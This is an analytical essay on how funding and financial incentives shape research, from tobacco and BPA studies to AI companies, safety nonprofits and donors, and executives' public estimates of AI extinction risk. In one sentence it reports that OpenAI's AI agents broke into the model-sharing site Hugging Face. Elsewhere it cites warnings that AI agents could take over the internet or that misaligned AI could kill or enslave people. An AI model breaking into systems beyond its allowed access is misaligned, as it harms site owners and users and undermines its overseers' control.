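Comparisons can mislead at the analysis stage too. In the 1990s the tobacco company R.J. Reynolds helped design and run a study of secondhand smoke in 16 American cities. *The Tobacco Industry's Role in the 16 Cities Study* recounts how the researchers combined measurements from workplaces that restricted smoking with those from workplaces that did not. This made average exposure at work look low compared with exposure at home, and the industry used the result to oppose smoking bans. The same data, arranged differently, showed substantial exposure at work.

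### An example of selective publication

Suppose a product is harmful but the harm is hard to detect, so each study has only a 40% chance of finding it. A company runs ten studies and a group of universities runs another ten. As expected, four studies in each set find harm and six don't. The company publishes all six studies that found no harm and one of the four that did. The universities publish all four studies that found harm but only three of the other six, because journal editors tend to find negative results dull.

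| | Found harm | Found no harm | Share finding harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Studies each group ran | 4 | 6 | 40% |
| Studies the company published | 1 | 6 | 14% |
| Studies the universities published | 4 | 3 | 57% |

The odds ratio between the two published sets is 1/6 divided by 4/3, or 0.125, very close to the figure for mobile phones. Every published number is true, and both groups ran equally good experiments. Excluding the company's papers because of this gap would leave a figure of 57%, which is also wrong.

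Bias is harder to identify in real cases because outsiders rarely know how many studies are missing. *Negative pressure wound therapy* examined trials of a device that treats wounds with suction. One manufacturer had sponsored about two-thirds of the randomized trials, and the reviewers could not get the results of some unpublished ones. They warned of possible bias but said the available data were too limited to show how sponsorship had affected the findings.

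### How much proof is enough?

Researchers also have to decide when the evidence is strong enough to call something harmful. Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis *inductive risk*. If scientists wrongly call a product dangerous, the manufacturer loses sales, whereas if they wrongly call it safe, its users get sick. For a given amount of data, demanding stronger proof of harm makes the first mistake rarer and the second more common.

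The philosopher Heather Douglas argued in 2000 that such choices arise throughout a study, including when scientists describe what they see. Her main example was a 1978 experiment in which rats ate dioxin, a toxic industrial by-product. Over the next 12 years, pathologists who examined slides of the same rats' livers disagreed about how many showed cancer. The last group, working for the paper industry, counted the fewest. Borderline slides are ambiguous, so a pathologist who worries more about false alarms will reasonably classify more of them as harmless.

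If every scientist has to weigh the two mistakes, it seems hard to object when a company weighs them in its own favor. Torsten Wilholt, another philosopher, answered this objection in 2009, using the insensitive BPA rats as one of his examples. Scientists have to rely on the work of strangers whose values they don't know, so they adopt shared conventions about such things as significance thresholds and controls. On this view, research is biased when somebody breaks those conventions to make a preferred result more likely. The definition is useful because one can apply it without knowing much about a researcher's motives, though it assumes that the conventions themselves are fair.

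The usual 5% threshold limits how often a study finds harm that isn't there, but not how often it misses real harm. Studies with few subjects can use this threshold and still miss a real effect most of the time. The phone experiments typically had about 20 volunteers.

Regulators' conventions have similarly influenced assessments of BPA. *Good laboratory practice* is a set of official rules, mostly about documentation and procedure, that commercial testing laboratories follow and university laboratories usually do not. *Why Public Health Agencies Cannot Depend on Good Laboratory Practices* criticizes regulators for calling BPA safe mainly because of a few industry-funded studies that met these rules. According to *Impact of Bisphenol A and its alternatives on oocyte health*, the U.S. Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also examined eight animal studies that had reported harm and set aside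 seven, for reasons that included unclear methods and too few doses or animals. These objections are sensible and guard against false alarms. But a well-documented study can still miss harm if its rats don't respond to the chemical, so a regulator that checks the paperwork more strictly than the choice of animal accepts missed harms more readily than false alarms.

### Funding the scientists who already agree

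A company can change what a field believes without changing any scientist's mind. Bennett Holman and Justin Bruner called this *industrial selection* in 2017 and used a mathematical model to show how it works. Scientists in the model honestly prefer different methods, some of which happen to favor the company's product. The company funds the scientists who use those methods. Those scientists then publish more, attract more students and train them in the same methods, which spread through the field.

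Industry money can change what a literature reports without changing any laboratory's methods. Suppose five laboratories use a method that finds harm in 60% of studies, and five others use one that finds it in 20%. If all ten publish equally often, 40% of papers report harm. If a company then pays the second five to publish four times as much, the figure drops to 28%.

Holman and Bruner give the historical example of drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats. Many doctors prescribed them after heart attacks in the 1970s and 1980s, because irregular heartbeats after a heart attack are a warning sign of sudden death. Companies supported researchers who judged the drugs by whether the heartbeat became regular, which was quick to measure and usually produced favorable results. In a government-funded trial that counted deaths, reported in 1989, patients on two of the drugs died more than twice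 as often as patients on a placebo. Most of the researchers who had used the quicker test believed in it, so requiring them to declare their funding would not have revealed the mistake.

### When the independent studies are wrong

Huss's team warned against treating the independent studies as the standard for judging the sponsored ones. They wrote that if public agencies and charities tended to fund researchers with an environmentalist agenda, the resulting studies might exaggerate the effects of phone radiation. They noted that the experiments with mixed funding were of the highest quality. They had also left out one study because its sponsor sold devices that shield people from the radiation and so stood to benefit from a finding that it was dangerous.

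Later evidence has not supported the alarming phone studies. Pophof, Kuhne and colleagues, in *The effect of exposure to radiofrequency electromagnetic fields on cognitive performance* (2024), pooled results from 50 experiments with 2,433 people and found no significant effect in any analysis. Australia's radiation safety agency, ARPANSA, notes in *WHO systematic review finds no evidence that RF-EMF exposure impacts cognitive performance* (2024) that the certainty of the findings ranged from high to low, depending on the task. The World Health Organization partly funded the review. Critics replied in *The WHO-commissioned systematic reviews on health effects of radiofrequency radiation* (2025) that the organization's reviews on this subject provide no assurance of safety.

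Chance may account for some of the earlier positive results. A publicly funded phone study typically reported ten outcomes. If the radiation had no effect and the outcomes were unrelated, the probability of at least one significant result would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, but 82% of these studies reported one. The industry's studies typically reported 17 or 18 outcomes, which raises the probability to about 59%, but only 33% reported a significant result. The outcomes in a single experiment are usually related, which makes the 40% and 59% figures too high. This is therefore only a hint that the industry's studies may have reported too few effects, even if phones are harmless, and that the public ones may have reported too many.

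Pophof's review doesn't really vindicate the industry either, because the industry's own experiments had not tested mental performance. The review also left out changes in the brain's electrical activity, which many of the original studies had measured.

The evidence on BPA looks worse for the companies. *Bisphenol A* (Charkiewicz, Omeljaniuk and Nikliński, 2024) reports that the chemical damages many organs in animals, but that its effects on people need years more research. In 2023 the European Food Safety Authority cut the daily intake it considers tolerable by a factor of 20,000, although other European agencies disputed its method. The BPA and phone studies had similar funding effects, but independent researchers seem to have been closer to the truth about BPA and further from it about phones.

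People who profit from an alarm can also pay for research. In the 1990s, lawyers preparing to sue vaccine manufacturers paid the British doctor Andrew Wakefield more than £400,000 while he was investigating a supposed link between the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine and autism. He did not mention the money in his 1998 paper, which the journal retracted in 2010. This is one notorious case, and it involved misconduct as well as funding. Researchers have measured the effect of industry money far more often than that of money from campaigners or litigants, so nobody can say with confidence which effect is larger.

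### Company money in computing and AI

Computer scientists began to count their own ties to industry fairly late. In *The Grey Hoodie Project*, Abdalla and Abdalla (2021) looked up the funding of computer science professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto, and could trace it for 149 of them. Of those, 77 (52%) had at some point received grants or awards from large technology companies. Among professors who had written about the ethics of AI, the figure was 19 of 33 (58%). It rose to 32 of 33 when they also counted past jobs, internships and student funding.

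These figures show how common the ties were by 2020, but they don't measure the effect on anyone's research. Another 118 professors had published too little about their funding to be classified. The rate for ethics researchers is also no higher than for AI professors in general, of whom 48 out of 83 (58%) had company funding, so there is no sign that companies singled out the people most likely to criticize them. The paper compares technology companies with the tobacco industry and acknowledges doing so partly to "leverage the negative gut reaction" readers have to tobacco. It also notes that lawsuits uncovered documents revealing the tobacco companies' intentions, and that no such documents were available for technology companies.

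Abdalla and Abdalla observe that Google has treated funding as a reason to doubt research when it suited the company. It questioned work by the Campaign for Accountability, a watchdog group, because Google's rival Oracle was paying for it. By the same reasoning, Google's funding is a reason to doubt the research it pays for.

Industry ties are easier to see in research on social media. Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026), in *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, examined 295 articles in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. They searched public records for authors who had worked for Meta, X, Google or Microsoft, taken their money, or written papers with their staff, within the three to five years that the journals' disclosure rules cover. They found such ties in 49% of the articles, but only 20% of all the articles mentioned any. Of the 227 articles that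 declared no competing interests, 42% had such ties.

A tie in this count can be weak. The most common was having written a paper with a company employee, and a Microsoft grant counts even if the article is about Twitter. But public records also miss many ties. When Bak-Coleman's team checked the résumés of academic editors, their search had picked up only 14% of the years in which a company had funded the editors.

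Company support was also highly concentrated. Only 21% of the 1,210 authors had any tie, and a tenth of them accounted for 79% of the years of support. The same people often judged other researchers' work. Academic editors with recent ties handled about a third of the papers the team could check, and none of the published articles disclosed the editors' ties. The team estimated that four in five articles had a tie somewhere among their authors, editors or reviewers, though that figure relies partly on a guess about anonymous reviewers.

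Company ties also varied by topic. They were unusually common in research on why people share false news and unusually rare in research on how the platforms themselves shape what spreads. One would expect this pattern if companies preferred to study their users' mistakes rather than their own designs. Bak-Coleman and colleagues say they can't tell whether company money changed what scientists studied or, through industrial selection, went to scientists who were already studying those topics. They also didn't test whether researchers with ties reached more reassuring conclusions than others working on the same topic. Two of the four authors, West and Carl Bergstrom, had minor ties to technology companies themselves, disclosed in the paper, including conference expenses, a paid talk and funding for their research center.

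*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compared the AI research that companies and universities choose to do. It covered 9,439 papers on generative AI, the kind that produces text or images, published between January 2020 and March 2025 by Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and six leading American universities. Of these, 1,178 were about safety or reliability. Company researchers concentrated on testing models before release and on alignment, or getting a model to behave as its makers intend. Research on bias and ethics came mostly from universities.

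The team then searched titles and abstracts for problems that arise once people are using a product, such as misinformation, medical and financial uses, persuasion, and false statements by chatbots. Only 4% of company papers dealt with any of these. Companies had published 8 papers on misinformation and universities had published 53, but neither group had published anything on users becoming addicted or emotionally attached to chatbots. Strauss's team thinks companies avoid these subjects partly because the findings could be used against them in court.

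That explanation is reasonable, but the comparison supports it only weakly. Universities had no such worry, yet only 6% of their papers covered the same problems. Companies also devoted a larger share of their research to safety and reliability overall, 16% against 12%. A keyword search will miss relevant papers that use other words. The researchers recommend more disclosure by AI companies and belong to a project that promotes it.

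Their other explanation is that people worried about existential risk have strongly influenced what the companies study. If so, the companies' choice of topics does not resemble the tobacco committee's. The companies publish a good deal about the risk that powerful models will escape human control, and comparatively little about harm from products already on sale. Alignment research also has commercial value, because a model that follows instructions is easier to sell, so the number of papers is a poor guide to how seriously a company takes the danger. Publication counts also omit unreleased work. Strauss and colleagues found that Google DeepMind's published output fell steeply between 2023 and 2024, and cite reports that the company may have been holding research back for competitive reasons.

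## What do AI companies, investors and critics gain from high or low risk estimates?

Cigarette companies had nothing to gain from telling smokers that cigarettes were deadly. The incentives of AI companies are less clear. Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general AI models, need customers, investors, skilled staff and tolerant governments. A high estimate of existential risk could make some of these easier to get and others harder. The companies' critics also have something to gain from risk estimates.

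| Group | What it gains from a low estimate | What it gains from a high estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developers | Freedom to build and sell, calmer customers and investors | A reputation for powerful products, rules that smaller rivals can't afford, less attention to present harms |
| Diversified technology firms and chipmakers | Growing sales of chips, computing power and AI services | For the largest firms, protection from newcomers; for chipmakers, very little |
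| Venture investors | Higher valuations and startups with few legal costs | A more valuable stake in any developer that strict rules protect |
| Safety nonprofits and their donors | Donors who own AI shares stay rich | Grants, staff, influence and proof that they were right |
| Academics | Company grants, computing power and jobs | Grants from safety funders, public attention |
| Critics who study present harms | Attention, grants and legislators' time for their own subjects | A public more willing to accept strict rules for AI in general |

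These entries are inferences from how each group earns its living, and they don't show that anybody has changed an estimate to suit.

Chipmakers have the clearest interest in low estimates. Nvidia sells to nearly every developer, so it gains little from rules that shut some of them out, and a limit on training large models would directly reduce its sales. Such a limit would also hurt Google, Microsoft and Meta, but they could rely on revenue from advertising and software. OpenAI and Anthropic have no comparable business. A venture firm's interest depends on its investments, since a fund with a large stake in one leading developer might profit from the same rules that would hurt a fund with stakes in dozens of startups.

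Researchers who study present harms, such as biased software, deepfakes and misinformation, are also an interested party. They compete with researchers who study existential risk for attention and money, and in November 2023 ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on subjects like theirs. Many of them believe that talk of extinction distracts from present harms, and they would gain if others agreed.

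### How fear could help a developer

Doomsday talk makes a product sound powerful, and *Nature*'s editors argued in 2023 that it also encourages investment and a race between nations. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, found no evidence that the warnings had caused any investment. Funding for generative AI rose nearly eightfold in 2023, to $25.2 billion, but ChatGPT, released at the end of 2022, could easily have caused both the spending and the alarm. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk, but anyone can check when ChatGPT was released.

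Anthropic began trading in November 2026 in the biggest public offering ever, despite public anxiety that AI "threatens lives and livelihoods", according to Scripps News' *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company* (2026). The offering doesn't settle the matter either, because the danger may have impressed investors, or they may not have believed in it.

A more concrete benefit could come from regulatory capture, in which a regulator ends up serving the companies it is supposed to control. Suppose a new law requires a safety test that costs $10 million. That is 0.1% of a year's revenue for a developer earning $10 billion a year, and half of a year's revenue for a startup earning $20 million. The large developer might willingly pay for the test if the law would drive the startup out of the market.

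Andrew Ng, who co-founded the research group Google Brain, argued in 2023 that some large companies were spreading fear of extinction because they didn't want to compete with open-source models, which anyone can download and modify. LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture. David Sacks, a venture capitalist then advising the White House on AI, said the same of Anthropic in 2025. In *Behind the AI ‘Extinction’ Power Bid*, Ahmed (2026) accuses AI firms of using unproven warnings to justify restrictions on smaller rivals. Some of these critics had interests of their own. Meta was giving away its leading models at the time, so rules against releasing powerful models would have hurt the company, and Ng runs a fund that starts AI companies.

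Safety rules can favor or burden large developers, depending on how legislators write them. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed a bill aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models, partly because he thought smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. The bill would have put most of its costs on leading developers and spared most startups. A license that every AI company had to buy would burden startups more than large developers. Large developers could profit from such a license even if the danger were real, much as DuPont expected limits on CFCs to create a market for its substitutes.

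### The risk of a ban

The usual reply is that a company would be foolish to persuade people that its product might kill them all, because they might ban it. Swoboda's team argues more mildly that stoking fear of future AI would probably bring companies more regulation now.

Whether an AI developer would profit from frightening the public depends partly on how much the warnings raise the chance of a ban. Suppose a developer is worth $100 billion if it can operate and nothing if a government bans its product, and the chance of a ban is 1%. Its expected value is $99 billion. Now suppose that frightening the public would make the company look more impressive and keep out some rivals, raising its value to $105 billion if it could still operate. The warnings would be profitable only if the chance of a ban stayed below about 5.7%, because 94.3% of $105 billion is about $99 billion.

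A developer would therefore gain most if people took the danger seriously enough to be impressed but not enough to act. People who think the warnings are a sales pitch usually find extinction far-fetched, so they think a ban is unlikely and assume the companies do too. People who find extinction plausible can't imagine why a company would advertise it. Much of this disagreement about motives comes from a disagreement about how believable the danger is.

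Meta, the French company Mistral and the Chinese company DeepSeek have not regularly warned that their products might end the world. This counts against the idea that fear is good marketing, since one would expect every developer to use it if it were. It is weaker evidence against regulatory capture as a motive, because capture would mostly benefit companies already in the lead.

Many people who give high estimates own no part of an AI company. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 so he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering the effect on the company. Yudkowsky and Soares write in *Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders*, another part of their online supplement, that researchers were warning about smarter-than-human AI years before today's developers existed. They say they told Sam Altman and Elon Musk that founding OpenAI seemed foolish. They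 also mention Lina Khan, who as chair of the U.S. Federal Trade Commission in 2023 put the chance that AI will kill everyone at about 15% and called herself an optimist.

Yudkowsky and Soares describe themselves as having "zero corporate incentives". This is fair, but they have other incentives, because they have a book to sell and both have worked for a nonprofit that relies on donors who share their fears.

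A few people have risked their own money. Daniel Kokotajlo was willing to lose OpenAI shares worth millions of dollars to keep the right to criticize the company after he left. Current employees who own shares and still warn about their company's product are making what lawyers call a statement against interest, a claim that harms the speaker's own interests if others believe it. Listeners usually give such claims more weight because taking that risk is good evidence of sincerity, though sincere people can still be wrong about how dangerous the product is.

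### Do warnings about extinction distract from present harms?

Nicolas Kayser-Bril, head of journalism at AlgorithmWatch, a group that studies the harms of automated decisions, thinks AI companies have reversed the tobacco strategy. In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (2026), he argues that AI executives talk up future threats instead of asking for more research. In his view, this makes present harms seem small and suggests that only the companies can control what they have built. He notes that even the nuclear industry always played down the risk of catastrophe.

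His main evidence is the timing. In March 2023, while the European Union was negotiating its AI Act, Musk and some other executives signed a letter calling for a moratorium on new language models, but none of them stopped work. By September the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, was repeating the industry's words about extinction and praising the voluntary rules the industry had written in the United States.

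The executives' failure to stop makes the letter look insincere, but even a sincere signatory had a reason to keep going, because a company that paused alone would have fallen behind those that didn't. GPT-4, which was much more capable than its predecessors, also came out that March and gave people a new reason to worry. The AI Act still contained many rules about present harms when it became law in 2024. Kayser-Bril says the companies probably noticed that the story worked rather than agreeing on a plan in secret, which is plausible but hard to test.

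Swoboda and colleagues rewrote the distraction argument as two premises. The first is that talk of existential risk has four effects:

- It increases hype and investment.
- It lets technology executives dominate policy discussions while they argue for regulating themselves.
- It lets companies steer public debate toward the future.
- It leads politicians to write laws about future AI.

The second premise is that anything with these effects distracts from present harms.

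The team thinks the evidence for most of the first premise is poor. AI executives are prominent in policy debates, but so were tobacco and energy executives, who usually played risks down. Politicians have also addressed AI's present harms. Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and similar problems the same year he vetoed the bill on catastrophic risk, and President Biden's 2023 order on AI covered bias, fraud and lost jobs.

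The second premise assumes that attention to one danger takes attention away from another, but fear of extinction might make people more worried about AI in general. Swoboda's team concedes that some trade-offs are real. For example, removing biased and abusive text from a model's training data could reduce present harms without reducing the risk of extinction.

Some AI executives have also made the distraction argument. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said that existing problems with AI deserved full attention and dismissed futuristic predictions. Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI developer Cohere, criticized the focus on doomsday scenarios at Britain's AI Safety Summit in 2023. Their comments suggest that talk of extinction doesn't help every AI company, since Clegg and Gomez would otherwise have had good reason to encourage it.

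### The headline experiment

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether reading about extinction makes people less worried about present harms. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, all American except 1,500 British participants in the second study. They published their hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to report only the convenient results.

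Participants were randomly assigned to four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with short opening texts, one group about AI's existential risks, another about its immediate risks and the third about its benefits. The fourth read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that differences in tone wouldn't affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. The table compares the group that read about existential risks with the group that read no headlines.

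| What people rated | Study (people) | Scale | Change in rating | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 (3,000) | 1–5 | +0.28 | under 0.005 |
| | 3 (4,800) | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 (3,000) | 1–5 | +0.18 | under 0.005 |
| | 3 (4,800) | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 (3,000) | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
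| | 3 (4,800) | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 (3,000) | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 (4,800) | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The last column shows roughly how likely a difference this large would be to arise by luck. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted these probabilities upward because they tested 69 hypotheses.

The existential headlines made people think AI slightly more capable of causing a catastrophe, but this effect became uncertain when the third study also used a 10-point scale. If the headlines had distracted people from immediate harms, the ratings of those harms should have fallen, but only one did. In the second study, readers of the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower, a difference that just missed statistical significance at the usual 0.05 level. The larger third study did not replicate this result, and every group in it considered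 immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people forget about biased software or lost jobs. The paper's title is a little stronger than its results. Hoes was more careful in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying only that talking about distant dangers does not automatically make people less alert to present ones. Reading five headlines is also very different from following years of news coverage.

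The experiment tested only individuals' opinions. Participants could rate both dangers highly without having to choose between them, whereas a legislature has limited time and a foundation has a limited budget. Kayser-Bril's complaint is mainly about politicians, so a survey of the public can't test it. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same distinction and says the finding leaves open what happens to institutional agendas, funding and regulation.

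The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, who once made the distraction argument, also separates the effect on individual opinion from the effect on groups that influence policy. He now thinks he was wrong about both, because people worried about extinction and people worried about present harms have often benefited from each other's work, as they did with Biden's order. This is one well-informed person's judgment, and nobody has yet measured the effect on policy nearly as carefully as the headline experiment measured the effect on individual opinion.

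### Who pays the people who warn?

Sacks has also attacked the donors who fund AI safety. Fortune (2025) reported his claim that public distrust of AI is manufactured. He relied on the work of Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who has documented hundreds of groups that favor strict regulation of AI or a halt to its development. She traces more than $1 billion of spending on existential risk to a few donors connected with effective altruism, including the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn.

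The existence of this money doesn't show that it caused the distrust. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) concluded that campaigns centered on extinction had failed to mobilize people for long, and that concern rose more when messages were about jobs, relationships or mental health. An advocate who wanted only a large public following would do better to talk about unemployment. The financial reward for a high estimate of extinction risk comes mostly from a few wealthy donors who already believe in it.

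Those donors now give much more. Coefficient Giving, the foundation that Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna started under another name, committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. It expected to commit over $1 billion in 2026, according to its own *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, and committed $352 million in August alone. A group's staff can depend heavily on one such donor. Stan (2026) reports in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that the safety nonprofit Redwood Research is funded by a $36 million grant from Coefficient. OpenAI brought in Redwood to investigate after OpenAI's AI agents broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face.

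Some of the donors also have money in AI. According to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, Tallinn led a $124 million investment in Anthropic in 2021 and is the main funder of SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates AI companies' safety practices. An Anthropic researcher advises SaferAI on its rating method. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* acknowledges that three downgrades by SaferAI suggest its ratings aren't simply friendly, but argues that an investor in a drug company who funded an evaluation of its drug would have to disclose the connection. Coefficient also has AI investments, and some of the future proceeds will go to fighting malaria, according to Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026).

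Much more money may come from AI companies' own staff, though only part of it would go to AI safety. Many of Anthropic's founders and employees have close ties to effective altruism, according to The New Indian Express' *From Carnegie to Claude* (2026). Anthropic's seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their shares, and the company has pledged 5% of its stock (KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*). Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, projected that AI wealth would add about $40 billion a year to American giving if Anthropic and OpenAI both went public. Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* quotes an estimate of $370 billion in new charitable assets.

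A founder who plans to give billions to malaria or AI safety is less greedy than one who plans to keep the money, but still has a reason to understate risk, because a higher share price would leave more to give away. The founder may also find it easier to excuse a conveniently low estimate because the money will do good.

Nonprofits that rely on AI wealth may also have mixed incentives. Stan writes that "independent scrutiny of frontier AI is becoming a derivative of frontier AI valuations". Such a group gains if donors think the danger is serious, but it could lose its funding if governments think it serious enough to shut the companies down. The message that would bring in the most money is that the risk is large but that careful companies and more research can manage it. This prediction is based only on incentives, and some safety groups do call for a halt.

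In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) asked others in the field how likely leading AI companies were to lose, say, 80% of their value within two years. Chen suspected that Moskovitz and Tallinn were heavily exposed to such a loss. One person replied that the loss might be fine, since safety funding would be worth much less if AI had stalled.

### Why the totals are a poor guide to motive

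The commercial side has far more money. Anthropic raised $81 billion when it went public and ended its first day worth about $1.75 trillion, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). Coefficient expected to commit $1 billion to AI safety in 2026. That is better compared with the $81 billion, since both are sums committed or raised within a year, while the $1.75 trillion is investors' valuation of the whole company. Still, a 1% fall in that valuation would erase $17.5 billion, roughly 17 times Coefficient's expected commitment.

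This compares only one company with one foundation, and developers also pay for safety research themselves, but no plausible addition to safety funding would close the gap. The balance is different in politics, where committees that favor safety rules had become a major source of funds by October 2026 (Hashim and Irwin, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*).

These totals affect how much research and publicity each side can buy, but they are a poor guide to why a particular person gives a high or low estimate. Most people who work for a technology company own a tiny part of it and could keep a similar job if AI spending fell. A campaigner at a small nonprofit earns far less than an AI executive, but their whole income may depend on donors continuing to believe that AI is dangerous.

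The size of that incentive depends on what the person could earn elsewhere. Suppose a safety researcher earns $150,000 at a nonprofit that would close if donors stopped worrying. If an AI company would then hire the researcher for $400,000, the closure would raise their income. A campaigner who earns the same salary but could get only $90,000 elsewhere would lose $60,000 a year. An AI company employee with $5 million in shares would lose $4 million in the crash that Chen described.

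The incentive to misstate risk also depends on whether the person's own words could cause the loss. One engineer's opinion hardly affects a company's share price, so the $4 million gives the engineer little reason to lie in public, though it may well make reassuring arguments more appealing. A campaigner who publicly cut their estimate to nearly zero could lose their job within weeks. A chief executive's statements can move the share price and influence legislators, and executives often own a great deal of stock. The enormous sums in AI therefore matter most when judging estimates from company leaders and the largest investors.

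## What have AI companies and investors said about the risk, and what have they lobbied for?

In 2018 Seth Baum, who studies catastrophic risks, looked for signs that anyone was using doubts about superintelligence (AI much smarter than people) the way cigarette companies had used doubts about whether smoking causes cancer. He defined this "politicized skepticism" as public doubt intended to achieve something other than a better understanding of the subject, such as avoiding regulation. He found only hints of it. Skeptics were not paying for advertising campaigns, and most seemed to be arguing in good faith. A survey of 45 projects trying to build AI with general intelligence had found only two that dismissed the risks.

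Baum thought this could change if regulation threatened large profits. Technology companies had enough money to copy the tobacco strategy, and they employed many of the experts best placed to judge the danger. But he also said that companies might instead express concern about superintelligence to look responsible and avoid regulation, much as polluters advertise their concern for nature. His prediction is hard to refute because it allows for both reassurance and alarm. The part about copying the tobacco strategy can be tested, though, because the companies have since become enormously valuable and lawmakers have tried to regulate them.

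### What executives have said

In late 2024 the journalist Garrison Lovely collected technology executives' statements about extinction in *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?*, published in Obsolete. The table includes several of these statements, along with earlier and later ones by the same people.

| Speaker | Date and audience | Statement |
|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | February 2015, personal blog | Superhuman AI is "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity" |
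| | May 2023, U.S. Senate | His worst fear is that the industry will cause "significant harm to the world" |
| | September 2026, *Fortune* | Companies should treat even a 6% chance of extinction as intolerable |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | October 2023, podcast | There is a 10 to 25% chance of a catastrophe on the scale of civilization |
| | September 2026, public statement | The industry should slow down |
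| Mark Zuckerberg, Meta | 2016, interview | Fear of an AI takeover is "more hysterical" than valid |
| | August 2026, essay on Meta's site | It is surprising that AI developers' talk is "so filled with doom" |
| Jensen Huang, Nvidia | November 2023, *The New Yorker* | AI is no different from how microwaves work |
| | September 2026, CBS | There is a 0% chance that the world will end by 2030 |
| Jeff Bezos, Amazon | 2018, public remarks | The idea of an AI overlord that kills everyone is "overhyped" |
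| | December 2023, podcast | AI is much more likely to save us than to destroy us |
| Marc Andreessen, investor | June 2023, his firm's site | AI is not alive and will not decide to kill anyone |
| | October 2023, his firm's site | Slowing AI down will cost lives |

Altman has changed his emphasis most often. At the 2023 Senate hearing, Senator Richard Blumenthal read Altman's 2015 sentence back to him, suggested that he might have had jobs in mind, and asked for his biggest nightmare. Altman talked about jobs. He gave the answer in the table only after another witness, the psychologist Gary Marcus, told the senators that employment was not Altman's worst fear. Two weeks later Altman signed a public statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, which suggests that he wasn't trying to hide his opinion from lawmakers.

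By that November Altman was saying, "I actually don't think we're all going to go extinct." His long blog post in September 2024 didn't mention extinction. In Lovely's view, Altman and Amodei had both become more optimistic as their companies grew and came under pressure from investors and regulators, though he allowed that their views might really have changed. Amodei had just published a 14,000-word essay on the good that AI could do, partly because he had a reputation as a "doomer".

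Events in 2026 do not fit this explanation well. OpenAI and Anthropic were far more valuable than in 2024, and both were preparing to sell shares to the public, yet their chief executives sounded more alarmed. In July Altman still said that AI probably wouldn't kill everyone, and he declined to put a number on the risk (TMZ, *OpenAI's Sam Altman Won't Put a Number on A.I. Wiping Out Humanity*, 2026). On September 12 Amodei warned that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six to 12 months unless companies spent more time on safeguards (Veiga, *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity*, 2026). Altman agreed with him about the "need to pace the frontier" (Hindustan Times, *AI 'doomsday' debate*, 2026).

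Both men spoke days after a researcher's resignation from Anthropic had put human extinction in the headlines, when reassurance would have been less convincing. AI had also become much more capable. Either could explain the change in tone, and we can't tell which from the dates alone.

Altman still gives no estimate of his own. When an interviewer suggested a 10% chance of extinction, he replied that he didn't know how anyone could calculate such a figure, but that everyone involved had a tremendous responsibility "whether it's 10 or eight or six" (The News International, *OpenAI's Sam Altman rules out IPO this year*, 2026). This is a reasonable position, but it means that nobody can compare his public estimate with a private one. In November, Paul Christiano, a safety researcher on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, put the chance that misaligned AI would leave people dead, enslaved or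 otherwise unable to live normally within a year at "maybe 20 percent" (Wilkins, *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved”*, 2026). He had published similarly high estimates of an AI takeover in 2023, before he joined the board.

In 2023, Amodei put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong for civilization at 10 to 25%, counting both people misusing AI and AI acting on its own. Journalists often describe this as his probability of human extinction, but many such disasters would leave survivors. *Sam Altman addresses AI doomsday fears in new interview* (Shontell, 2026) sets Amodei's range beside Elon Musk's 10 to 20%, but the comparison is weak evidence of which man is more worried unless both mean the same event.

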